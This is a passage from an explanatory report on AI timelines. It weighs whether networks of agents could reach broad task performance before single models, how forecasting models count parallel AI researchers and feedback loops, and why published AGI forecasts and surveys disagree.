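Ngo (2019) agreed with part of Drexler's forecast in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, written after several months of conversations with him. Ngo thought it plausible that AI services would replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single system outperformed people at nearly all of them. For example, a service might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them without understanding the law as they do.

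His doubts were about the most capable systems. He argued that many complex tasks don't divide neatly. To write his comments, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went and draw on broad background knowledge. It is hard to see how one service could maintain that understanding while another wrote the comments, unless the two shared nearly all their information.

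Drexler's chemical company suggests a reply. Much of the economy already consists of jobs that people have divided, often at great expense, so that no worker needs to understand the whole. A network could take over those jobs one at a time. The reply is weaker for work that organizations still leave to one person, such as judging a strategy or a theory. If broad task performance requires nearly all cognitive work, the date depends on when AI systems can do the work that can't be divided.

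Ngo also pointed out that people use mostly the same mental faculties for most tasks. If a legal service and a medical service both need to read carefully, plan and infer what somebody wants, developers of a unified system could build those abilities once instead of twice. Such a system would also need less retraining if it learned new tasks quickly.

Events since 2019 have favored Ngo on this point. Drexler thought it hard to imagine what it would mean for a single system to generalize across the full range of human knowledge, and his main example of a specialized service was translation. Today's general models translate, write code, and answer questions about chemistry and accounting with one set of parameters. People specialize partly because they learn slowly and can't copy their knowledge directly to someone else, and neither limitation applies to AI in the same way.

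A related objection is that general learning methods tend to overtake structure designed by people. Ngo noted that end-to-end training, in which a system learns every stage of a task together, was already outperforming other approaches on fairly simple tasks. He thought this was because people don't understand intelligence well enough to specify its best internal structure. Developers have trained parts of composite systems into single models, which fits this pattern.

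However, Ngo said that this isn't an argument against modular AI. It counts against systems whose modules and connections people have to specify or understand. A network in which agents learn for themselves whom to ask and what to send would avoid the objection. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which agents could buy skills from one another in a market without a central planner. Nobody knows yet whether such a network would learn faster than one model trained on the same experience.

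A network also needs an agent to coordinate it, and Ngo argued that combining specialists to perform new tasks would require a broad understanding of the world. If the coordinator must be almost as general as the single model the network is supposed to beat, the network can't reach general competence much earlier than that model. Drexler would reply that coordination is a narrower job, like managing a chemical plant. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the coordinator out of services too, in which case their remaining disagreement would be about how well a coordinator divided this way could compete with a unified agent. The comparison to a manager seems reasonable for familiar projects, but in unfamiliar ones most of the problem is often working out what the parts are.

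### The cost of passing work along

Complementary skills matter most when one project needs many of them. Suppose a project has ten parts and an agent has a 60% chance of being able to do each one, independently. Its chance of being able to do the whole project is only 0.6%. A network that covers 99% of such parts could do 90% of projects. But if the parts form a chain and each of the nine handoffs has a 95% chance of preserving everything the next agent needs, the network's success rate drops to 57%.

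Genewein et al. and Tomašev et al. both argue that AI agents should coordinate better than people, because agents can exchange information very quickly and copies of one model are less likely to pursue conflicting aims. A company's AI chief executive could in some sense talk to every employee, so the organization would need fewer layers of management.

Using copies of the same model weakens the patchwork argument, because the agents that coordinate most easily are also the most likely to share gaps. Even if the agents are fast, a coordinator that receives a 1,000-token report from each of 1,000 agents has to read a million tokens every round. Shorter reports reduce the reading but leave out more of each agent's information. Genewein and colleagues themselves expect coordination friction and communication overhead to grow as a group gets larger on a fixed budget.

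### Why adoption affects the date

A laboratory can test a new model on the day it finishes training, even if nobody has adopted it. A patchwork of agents can emerge from a market only after many organizations build agents, give them access to tools and data, and connect them. Tomašev and colleagues therefore say that its timing will depend on the economics of adoption as well as technical feasibility.

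Tomašev and colleagues focus on *transaction costs*, the costs of deploying agents and making them work with others. A firm may have to find a suitable agent, check that it is safe, connect it to old software and decide who pays when it makes a mistake. Standard protocols can reduce some of these costs. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol gives models a common way to connect to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol gives agents a common way to communicate with each other. Tomašev and colleagues think "hyper-adoption" could follow if such standards brought the cost of integration close to zero.

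A calculation shows why the change could be sudden. Suppose a job needs services from five organizations, each of which has connected its agents with probability $q$. All five are available with probability $q^5$. With half of organizations connected, a network can do 3% of such jobs. At 80% it can do 33%, and at 95% it can do 77%. It can do half of them once 87% of organizations are connected. If adoption starts at 50% and rises by 10 percentage points a year, reaching 87% takes 3.7 years. At 20 points a year it takes a little under two, so faster adoption brings the date forward by nearly two years with the same models.

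The benefits of adopting agents may also be hard to see at first. Tomašev and colleagues cite the *productivity J-curve*, in which measured productivity falls after firms adopt a major technology, then rises well above its old level. Their precedents are electricity and information technology. Productivity drops at first because firms spend time and money on reorganization before they get much in return. For example, a firm that diverts 10% of its staff for a year to redesign its work might produce 10% less that year. If output then runs 20% above the old level, the firm makes up the loss in six months. Someone who measured the agents' contribution only during the first year would conclude that they were harmful.

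Adoption matters much less if one developer builds the network on purpose. A large AI company could create hundreds of specialist agents, connect them on its own servers and test the result without waiting for anyone else. Tomašev and colleagues mention deliberate modular designs but concentrate on networks that emerge without a plan, because those are harder to make safe. Deliberate designs are probably more relevant to predicting the earliest date a network could reach general competence.

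A deliberately built network could reach broad task performance before any single model does, and a spontaneous network only afterward. Suppose a single model would get there in January 2032, and complementary skills would let a deliberately built network do so 18 months earlier, in July 2030. If the market takes another two years to connect the same agents, the spontaneous network arrives in July 2032, six months after the single model.

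Tomašev and colleagues don't give a year for patchwork AGI. Drexler claims that services come before general agents, while Liao and colleagues and Chang argue about what AGI requires, but these arguments don't yield a date either. To get a date that can be compared with an extrapolation from single models, a forecaster has to estimate how much the gaps in agents' abilities overlap, how reliably the network finds the right agent and how fast adoption grows.

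### How would anyone know it had arrived?

A network of agents is harder to test than a single model, on which a developer can run a fixed set of tests, because the network may belong to hundreds of companies and change every day. Tomašev and colleagues warn that nobody may notice immediately when a network becomes generally capable. The change could happen gradually as agents gain skills, or quickly if somebody introduces a better system for assigning work to existing agents.

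One paper proposes looking for a network that routinely solves tasks no member can solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking to count as general. Observers would track the hardest tasks the best groups can complete and how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities. They would also map which agents work together and look for stable clusters that exchange a lot of information, which the paper calls "intelligence cores".

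A network can meet the condition that no member can solve the task alone just because its members have access to different information. If one agent has access to a bank's records and another to a hospital's, neither can answer a question that needs both, however simple it is. A better test would give each member the whole network's tools, data and budget. If the strongest member then did as well as the network, the network's advantage would have come from better access rather than broader competence. The cluster maps are also weak evidence of broad competence, because busy agents may be exchanging routine orders.

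The date also depends on how much human help is allowed. Tomašev and colleagues note that including people arguably makes the idea trivial, since a network with enough human help could do anything people can do. But they would count a network as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense if it set its own objectives, coordinated the work and hired people only for narrow expert or physical tasks. A network might meet this weaker standard years before it could manage without human experts. Any forecast should state which tasks people may do and who sets the goals.

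### Large teams on long projects

Agent teams have already completed software projects that would take people a long time. In July 2026, one engineer used about 50 AI workflows to port Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The port covered 535,496 lines in 11 days. Genewein and colleagues list the port among feats that could become cheap enough for almost anyone to repeat.

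Porting a program is unusually well suited to a team of agents. The old program already defines what the new one should do, agents can divide the work by file, and developers can compare the two programs' behavior. The engineer also chose the goal, so the project is not evidence that a network could decide what software to build.

In February 2026, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini had 16 Claude agents write a C compiler, which turns C programs into machine instructions. After nearly 2,000 sessions and about $20,000 in model costs, the agents had produced 100,000 lines of code that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Carlini designed the tests and the environment in which the agents worked.

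The agents worked well in parallel while there were many separate failing tests, because each could choose a different one. Compiling Linux was effectively one large task, so all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved the problem by using GCC, an established compiler, for most of the kernel's files and the new compiler for the rest. The agents could then look for different bugs in different files, but only because a person had found a way to divide the task.

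Both projects are good evidence that agents can share a long job when their work can be checked reliably. They are weaker evidence that a network can do what its members can't do alone, since the C compiler team consisted of copies of one model and neither project was designed to compare the team with a single agent on the same budget. A single agent might have been able to finish either job, but more slowly.

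Agents have done less well on research projects. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, by Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), describes two case studies in which agents running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 worked on the research questions of unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result. People, rather than the agents, supplied the questions and judged the answers. Two papers are a small sample, but the agents failed at work whose conclusions no test suite could check, which is where success would most support the patchwork hypothesis.

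## How do timeline models count many AI workers running in parallel?

Composite systems can also bring forward the date of broad task performance by helping to build the next model. If an AI company runs thousands of copies of its best model as researchers, each new model may arrive sooner, and so may the systems that people build around it.

This speed-up brings forward the dates for both single models and composite systems, but it tends to shrink the composite systems' lead. In the earlier example, a constant uplift of 6 index points gave a lead of 4.8 months. If AI researchers doubled the pace of single models to 30 points a year, the same uplift would give a lead of only 2.4 months.

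### What a thousand copies are worth

A factory can double its output by doubling all its inputs and doing everything twice. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that doubling the inputs to research doesn't guarantee twice the progress. If two teams make the same discovery, the second team's work adds almost nothing, because everyone can already use the first team's result. Extra researchers therefore help only if they can divide the work, and some of the work has to wait for earlier results.

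Timeline models usually represent this loss with an exponent. If $N$ equally able workers run in parallel, their research effort is

$$R = N^\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. A thousand copies are worth about 8 workers if $\lambda$ is 0.3, 32 if it is 0.5 and 126 if it is 0.7.

The penalty applies to the number of workers but not to their speed, because a worker who thinks ten times as fast also gets through sequential steps faster. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a thousand copies that each work at ten times human speed count as about 316 people.

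More effort doesn't speed up progress by the same factor for long, because the easiest discoveries come first. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a standard equation in the economics of innovation:

$$\dot{A} = N^\lambda A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much training compute to reach the same performance. $\dot{A}$ is how fast it improves, and $\beta$ is how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

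Past growth rates reveal the ratio $\lambda/\beta$ but not $\lambda$ itself. If efficiency and research inputs both triple every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the ratio is 1. A forecaster who chooses a lower $\lambda$ then has to choose a lower $\beta$ as well. If a company suddenly had 1,000 times as many researchers and nothing else held them back, efficiency after $t$ years would have grown by a factor of

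$$\left(1 + \beta N^\lambda t \ln 3\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

| $\lambda$ (and $\beta$) | Research effort from 1,000 times the workers | Progress in the first year, in years at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8× | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 32× | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 126× | 6.0 |

Research effort differs 16-fold between the top and bottom rows, but progress differs by only about half. Changing $\lambda$ while leaving $\beta$ at 0.5 would give a wider range, from 3.1 to 7.7 years. A forecast that varies $\lambda$ alone therefore exaggerates $\lambda$'s effect.

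The exponent may not stay constant as the workforce grows. *Lossy self-improvement*, an Interconnects essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, argues that adding agents and compute brings more and more loss and repetition. With $\lambda = 0.5$ throughout, a million copies count as 1,000 workers. If the exponent fell to 0.3 after the first thousand copies, the million would count as only about 250. No human research team has been large enough to test whether the exponent falls in this way.

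### Experiments need computing power too

AI researchers have to test their ideas, which takes scarce chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If a company adds 1,000 researchers without adding chips, each one can run far fewer experiments.

How much this matters depends on whether labor and compute are *substitutes* or *complements*. They are substitutes when more thinking can replace an experiment, such as when a researcher finds a bug by reading the code instead of running it again. They are complements when every new idea needs its own experiment. A common formula covers both cases:

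$$X = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}E^\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}R^\rho\right)^{1/\rho}$$

$E$ is experiment compute, $R$ is the workers' effort, and $X$ is research output. If $\rho$ is 1, labor and compute are perfect substitutes. If $\rho$ is negative, they are complements, and output has a ceiling no matter how many workers the company adds. The table holds $E$ at 1 and uses $\lambda = 0.5$. The equal weights of one half are only for illustration.

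| Relationship between labor and compute | Output with 1,000 copies | Output with unlimited copies |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes ($\rho = 1$) | 16× | no limit |
| In between ($\rho$ close to 0) | 5.6× | no limit |
| Mild complements ($\rho = -0.155$) | 4.5× | 88× |
| Strong complements ($\rho = -1$) | 1.9× | 2× |

The choice of $\rho$ changes the output of 1,000 copies more than eightfold, and the data do little to narrow that choice. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to estimate how easily labor can replace experiment compute was inconclusive.

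Training also takes time. Forethought, a research organization, names fixed compute for experiments and the months needed to train each new generation as the two major obstacles to runaway progress in AI software. Suppose a new model takes six months of research and three months of training. With 32 times the research effort, the research takes about six days, but the whole cycle still takes 3.2 months, so progress is only 2.8 times as fast. If $\lambda$ were 0.7 instead of 0.5, the speed-up would rise only to 2.9.

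### How particular models handle it

In 2023, Tom Davidson published an influential model of *takeoff*, the period in which AI capabilities rapidly outgrow human ones. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that Davidson estimated the training compute needed for human-level AI from comparisons with the human brain. He then split hardware and software research into many tasks and modeled AI automating more of them as effective compute grew.

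Davidson's best-guess settings use a $\lambda$ of 0.7, which makes 1,000 copies worth 126 workers. Lowering it to 0.1 makes them worth only two, yet delays full automation by just five years, or by two years with his more aggressive settings. The delay is probably small because huge numbers of capable AI researchers exist only near the end of the simulation, after people have done most of the work. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected, so the same model with current data gives much earlier dates.

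Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) uses the same brain-based estimate and task-by-task automation. It then calculates how much software progress the available labor and compute produce. GATE also includes hardware research, so AI workers can eventually relieve the chip shortage as well as work around it.

The AI Futures Model concentrates on software, and it separates the number of AI workers from the quality of their judgment:

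1. As models improve, they take over more coding tasks.
2. The model adds up human and AI labor on each task. Plenty of labor on one task makes up only partly for a shortage on another.
3. It raises total coding labor to a power $\lambda$ of about 0.5.
4. It combines the result with experiment compute, treating the two as mild complements with a $\rho$ of −0.155.
5. It multiplies the output by *research taste*, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them.
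6. The resulting research improves software efficiency, with diminishing returns.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of the model's values rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. The effect of extra coders is among the least certain. The forecasters' 90% interval for how much unlimited coding labor would speed up research runs from 2 to 201 times.

These assumptions can move the forecast by years. The 2025 version predicted a superhuman coder about five years later than the group's previous model did. Including experiment compute accounted for about one year of the delay. Another two years came from giving less weight to AI's help before it can fully automate coding, partly because the old model had left out diminishing returns. Slower projected growth in compute and staff added a year, and various other estimates added the last year.

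Once AI systems do all the coding, research taste matters more than the number of copies, because the copies wait for chips while better taste makes each experiment more valuable. With the median settings, taste alone can't sustain an acceleration, since each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last. If the first doubling took 12 months, the next two would take about 14 and 17. But in 38% of the simulations, each doubling takes less time than the one before. In the group's previous model, each doubling took 0.7 times as long as the one before, so a first doubling of 12 months would be followed by doublings of about 8 and 6 months.

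In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project began to estimate the date of full coding automation mainly from *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, estimates that the uplift is now 2, that full automation requires 20, and that the uplift minus 1 doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 at that rate takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If the current uplift were only 1.04, roughly his lower bound, reaching 20 would take 45 months. An error in measuring the current uplift can therefore shift the date by about two years, roughly as much as the much lower $\lambda$ did in Davidson's model under aggressive settings.

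The update also accounts for developers having to train a new model before they can benefit from better algorithms, which slows the takeoff somewhat. One forecaster assigns a 25% chance to hidden bottlenecks that would make the takeoff last at least six months, however many workers are available.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) takes a very different approach, in which the number of AI workers drops out altogether. It assumes that people are always the bottleneck because they work more slowly than AI. If AI automates a share $f$ of tasks, the company's $L$ researchers can concentrate on the rest, and their contribution is

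$$\left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^\alpha.$$

The exponent $\alpha$ has the same role as $\lambda$. If it is 0.5, automating 90% of tasks raises research output 3.2-fold and automating 99% raises it tenfold. Adding a million copies changes nothing unless they let the company automate another task. This is a reasonable approximation while people still do important work, but it can't describe what happens after the last task is automated.

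None of these models has a long enough record to show which assumptions work best. *GATE* notes the lack of exercises that compare such models' past performance and predictions. Sarma and colleagues call for independent stress tests like those for climate models.

### Is the feedback loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in human labor or computing power. This requires each gain in capability to lead to a further gain at least as large. They write the condition as

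$$r \times e \times 6.5 > 1.$$

The first term, $r$, is the return to research, which corresponds to $\lambda/\beta$ in the earlier equation. The second, $e$, is the proportional rise in research effort from a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The last term means that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the index by about 0.065 points. If $r$ is 1, $e$ must be at least $1/6.5$, or about 15%.

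The paper roughly estimates $e$ from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain. The gain was probably close to zero in February 2025, and Anthropic's models improved by 16 index points between then and Claude Opus 4.8, so productivity rose by about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", though they seem to be strengthening.

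The conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. The 15% threshold assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, but the paper also cites an estimate of a tenfold gain. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the loop would already sustain itself.

The 9% is probably too high, though, because engineers may overestimate their own gains and labor is only one input to research. If labor accounted for a third of the total, a fourfold increase in effective labor would raise research effort by a factor of $4^{1/3}$, or 1.6. That is 3% per index point, well below either threshold.

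Cunningham and colleagues measure the effective labor of AI workers as $KC^\gamma$, where $K$ is inference compute, $C$ is capability and $\gamma$ is between 0.15 and 0.3. One more index point then adds as much effective labor as running 16% to 35% more copies. In this version, $e$ equals $\gamma$ times the share of research spending that goes to running AI workers. Companies don't publish that share, but to pass the 15% threshold it would have to be about half if $\gamma$ is 0.3, and practically all of research spending if $\gamma$ is 0.15.

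Two of the paper's authors describe the calibration as "very loose" in a METR note (2026). They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Forethought is more optimistic about how strong the loop could become after AI takes over all software research, when more efficient algorithms would let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. In the simplest case, progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1, and Forethought finds that it probably is. The two analyses disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Cunningham and colleagues' main estimate is exactly 1, on the boundary, and it describes research today rather than a world in which AI has replaced human researchers.

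Economic growth could strengthen the loop further, because a richer economy can pay for more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this effect. In one simple simulation, automating all software research and just 5% of work in other research sectors leads to explosive growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

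### What the evidence from AI companies can show

Most evidence on how much AI speeds up research comes from companies that sell AI or from workers' estimates of their own productivity.

| Measure | Result | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain among technical workers | 1.4× to 2× | self-reported, METR survey |
| Productivity gain at Anthropic, April 2026 | about 4× | self-reported by staff |
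| Coding speed-up in a METR study | 1.04× to 1.2× | measured, but probably biased downward |
| Code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic, 2024 to spring 2026 | about 8× | company's own count |
| Share of OpenAI's research compute used to run coding models internally, over six months | 100× | company's own figure |

The METR study probably understates the uplift from AI because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Counts of merged code probably overstate it, since an AI can write a lot of code that adds little to the research. The AI Futures Project relies partly on Anthropic's surveys to estimate how fast the uplift is growing. This is more defensible than using the surveys to estimate its size, because the trend can still be useful if engineers always overestimate their gains by a similar amount.

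OpenAI's 100-fold increase is the closest figure in the table to a count of AI workers, but its effect depends on how small a share of research spending initially went to running these models. The increase would raise research effort by about 5% if running the models made up an average of 1% of research spending, and by about 58% if it made up an average of 10%.

The survey figures are also hard to reconcile with METR's analysis of Anthropic, described earlier. If AI caused about 80% of the 1.9-fold acceleration there, as METR estimated, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. But if a fourfold gain in labor multiplies research effort by only 1.6, and training compute keeps growing about 4.5-fold a year, overall progress becomes 25% faster. Making progress 1.7 times as fast would take 2.7 times the research effort.

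Labor may therefore matter more than a one-third share implies, or METR may have credited AI with too much of the acceleration. If Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, as Naam suggests, that would account for some of the acceleration.

Direct tests of research skill have given mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues cite system cards in which models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to optimize a program, but often failed at complex debugging. Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. This suggests that models' research judgment is improving, but Anthropic ran the comparison itself.

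### Faster research on some tasks only

Like composite systems in general, AI systems that do research should do best when a program can check their work. They can easily tell whether a change makes code run faster, but testing a new model architecture takes much more compute. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts" that end when the easy improvements run out. If two stages of a process use equal amounts of compute and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the whole process becomes only 1.8 times as efficient. Even unlimited progress on that stage would at most double the efficiency of the whole process.

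Progress could also speed up more in coding and mathematics than in other professional work. Better algorithms might be enough for AI to surpass people at optimizing programs, while other kinds of work still lack enough training data. Suppose broad task performance is four years away and AI researchers could make half of the remaining work go three times as fast. If the two halves must be done one after the other, the wait falls to 2.7 years. A forecaster who applied the speed-up to all the work would predict 1.3 years.

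## Why do published timeline estimates disagree?

Published dates for highly capable AI range from 2028 to 2098. Forecasters disagree about AI itself, but they also predict different events, attach different conditions and answer differently worded questions. We need to know how much of the range these differences explain before asking how much depends on whether forecasters consider composite systems or single models.

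Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of many volunteer forecasters, has two long-running questions about general AI. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) sets an easier standard than *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records). AI Impacts, a research project, surveys people who publish at leading AI venues. Its latest round is *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives the dates. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) extrapolates from over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of how well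 language models did text-based tasks.

The table also includes three estimates of when AI will automate AI research or coding. The Metaculus dates are from its question list of 26 July 2026.

| Source | Date | Event | Condition | Method | Would a composite system count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2028 | An automated AI researcher | – | Company target | Probably |
| AI Futures Project | About May 2028 | AI fully automates coding | AI's speed-up of coding keeps growing at the estimated rate | Calculated from Daniel Kokotajlo's August 2026 estimates | Yes |
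| Metaculus, weakly general AI | August 2028 | One unified system passes four tests | None | Median of about 1,800 forecasters | Yes, unless its parts are specialized to the tests |
| Mertens and colleagues | 2030 | 88–97% success on most text-based tasks, at minimally sufficient quality | Recent trends continue | Trend extrapolation | The forecast is for language models themselves |
| METR | About 2032 | AI automates 99% of AI research and development | The model's assumptions hold | Simple economic model | Yes |
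| Metaculus, general AI | October 2032 | One unified system passes harder tests | None | Median of about 1,900 forecasters | Same as for weakly general AI |
| AI Impacts, all tasks | 2042 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | No major disruption to science | Survey from December 2024 | Yes |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | AI outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | It happens before 2100 | Panel medians | Yes, if somebody sells it as a system |
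| AI Impacts, all occupations | 2098 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | No major disruption to science | Same survey, different respondents | Yes |

OpenAI's date is a goal, and a company may set a goal it will probably miss. OpenAI's date and the AI Futures date also cover only AI research and coding, so neither is a forecast of broad task performance.

### Would a team of agents count?

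An early version of the easier Metaculus question, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, lists the four tests. The system must convince judges in conversation that it is human, score 90% on language puzzles that need common sense, reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT (a US college entrance exam), and explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play.

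A "single unified software system" must pass all four tests. Metaculus says the system should be able to discuss its own work, for instance by explaining its reasoning on an exam problem. This requirement is meant to exclude a system "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems specialized to tasks like the above".

A team of general agents should qualify under this wording. If five copies of one model share the work and one answers the judges' questions, no copy is specialized for a test. A program that sends exam problems to a mathematics model and the Atari game to a game-playing model would not qualify. A general agent that calls a game-playing program for one of the tests is a borderline case. In a dispute, the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author would decide by majority vote.

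The clause therefore excludes much of what the patchwork hypothesis predicts, but not teams of general agents. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a play-money prediction market tied to this question, at least one trader gave the "unified system" requirement as a reason for betting no.

The question's limit on SAT training data may matter more. It allows fewer than ten SAT exams, and a model trained on much of the public internet has probably seen more than that. This could help explain why the median forecast has moved later while models have improved. The median was April 2027 in one copy of the question page from 2025, November 2027 in a later copy and August 2028 by July 2026.

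The surveys have looser rules. The Forecasting Research Institute asks about "a commercially available AI system" and doesn't require the system to be unified, so a team of agents qualifies if a company sells it. The system can cost at most five times as much to run as equivalent human labor, which limits how many attempts or agents it can use. A network that emerged among hundreds of companies would be harder to classify, because nobody would be selling the whole network.

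AI Impacts asks about "unaided" machines, which excludes networks that need human help but allows any number of machines. OpenAI's charter, as METR quotes it, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at most economically valuable work, so it also allows more than one model.

Most of these dates therefore already apply to composite systems, whether or not the respondents had such systems in mind. A forecaster who moves the dates earlier to account for tools and teams could count the same gain twice.

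### A 56-year difference within one survey

AI Impacts asks about human-level AI in two ways. Some respondents estimate when unaided machines will be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimate when machines could be built to do any *occupation* better and more cheaply. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the results of the 2023 round and compares them with those from 2022.

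| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The later date for automating all occupations appears inconsistent with the earlier date for all tasks, because an occupation consists of tasks and machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. Each respondent saw only one of the two questions, so none had to notice the conflict. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi asks whether researchers really expect AI that does everything better than people to go largely unused for generations.

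According to Portfolio, AI Impacts' own researchers aren't sure why the gap is so large. Respondents to the occupations question may be thinking about adoption. AI Impacts asks whether machines "could be built", which is about feasibility, but Sarma and colleagues describe the question as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. If researchers who study these forecasts can read it that way, some respondents probably did too. People may also picture the hardest job they know when asked about "every occupation", but think of "every task" more abstractly.

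The calculation behind the dates adds more uncertainty. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Researchers then have to fit a continuous curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and both steps involve judgment (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*).

Suppose a respondent gives a 5% chance within 10 years, 10% within 20 and 25% within 50, but doesn't say when the chance reaches 50%. A logistic curve fitted to the three answers reaches 50% after about 74 years. If the curve uses the logarithm of time instead, it reaches 50% after about 130 years. Both curves are reasonable, but their dates differ by more than 50 years. This problem is worse for the occupations question because more of its 50% dates lie beyond the years that respondents considered.

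Smaller changes in wording also affect estimates. AI Impacts asks some people for the year by which a milestone has a given probability of happening, and others for the probability that it will happen by a given year. Sarma and colleagues report that framing can shift the result by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

Adamczewski pooled the 2023 answers about tasks and occupations and found a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. That range probably summarizes researchers' beliefs more fairly than either median, 2047 or 2116. The direction of change is more reliable than the dates, since both medians have moved earlier in each round since 2022.

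### Hard events with early dates

Harder events often don't have later dates, as they would if definitions explained most of the disagreement. AI Impacts' all-tasks question covers physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves out physical work, requires success on only 90% of the economically useful tasks in each occupation and allows the system to cost five times as much as a person. It does require the AI to beat a professional at the 90th percentile, but an AI that did every task better than human workers would at least come close to that standard. The Forecasting Research Institute's event is easier and should come first, yet the experts' date for it is eight years later.

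The estimates come from different groups of people and rest on different conditions. The median expert on the panel gives an 80% chance that the event will happen before 2100 and, if it does, a 50% chance that it will happen by 2050, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%. A straight line between the panel's median of 2050 and its upper quartile of 2065 puts that at about 2057. This is only approximate because it combines medians from different questions, but removing the condition delays the headline date by about seven years and increases the disagreement with AI Impacts.

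The panel is also predicting when more than half of its members will agree that AGI exists. Critics objected to earlier reporting of a similarly structured question about AI progress by 2030. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute then reworded the result to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to judge that a rapid-progress scenario had come closest to reality, which is different from a 23% chance that the scenario happens. For AGI, requiring a majority could add years if experts are slow to agree.

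Researchers disagree about whether AGI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a poll of 103 AI researchers, in which 22.3% said it does. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-prepared person, including tasks outside its original training. The respondents were judging the same systems by the same definition, so better forecasting wouldn't resolve this disagreement.

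Estimates can also differ because some are means and others are medians. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* has the same wording and criteria as the harder Metaculus question, but gives 2036 where Metaculus gives 2032. The Manifold market has few traders, and its figure is a mean, which a small chance of a very late date pulls upward. Metaculus reports the median. In 2025, the upper quartile on Metaculus was 12 years after the median and the lower quartile was less than five years before it, so the mean would have been later than the median.

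### How much later is broad than narrow?

The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same panel about a much narrower event, an AI that succeeds on 80% of METR's software tasks that take people eight hours or more. The median expert expects this by 2030, 20 years before AGI. The superforecasters expect it by 2028 and AGI by 2047.

This comparison keeps the respondents fixed, so it is a better guide than comparing two surveys. Breadth explains only part of the 20 years, since the AGI question also sets a higher standard of performance and requires the panel's agreement. Still, the comparison suggests that much of the disagreement is about what happens after AI can do long software tasks. Some forecasters expect most other office work to follow within a few years, and others expect it to take decades.

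Evidence from Mertens and colleagues favors broad progress over sudden jumps on narrow sets of tasks, at least for text. They looked for such jumps among more than 6,000 tasks from a US government database of occupations and found little sign of them; performance rose broadly instead. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. The study included only tasks suitable for a language model, so it provides little evidence about the other parts of an occupation.

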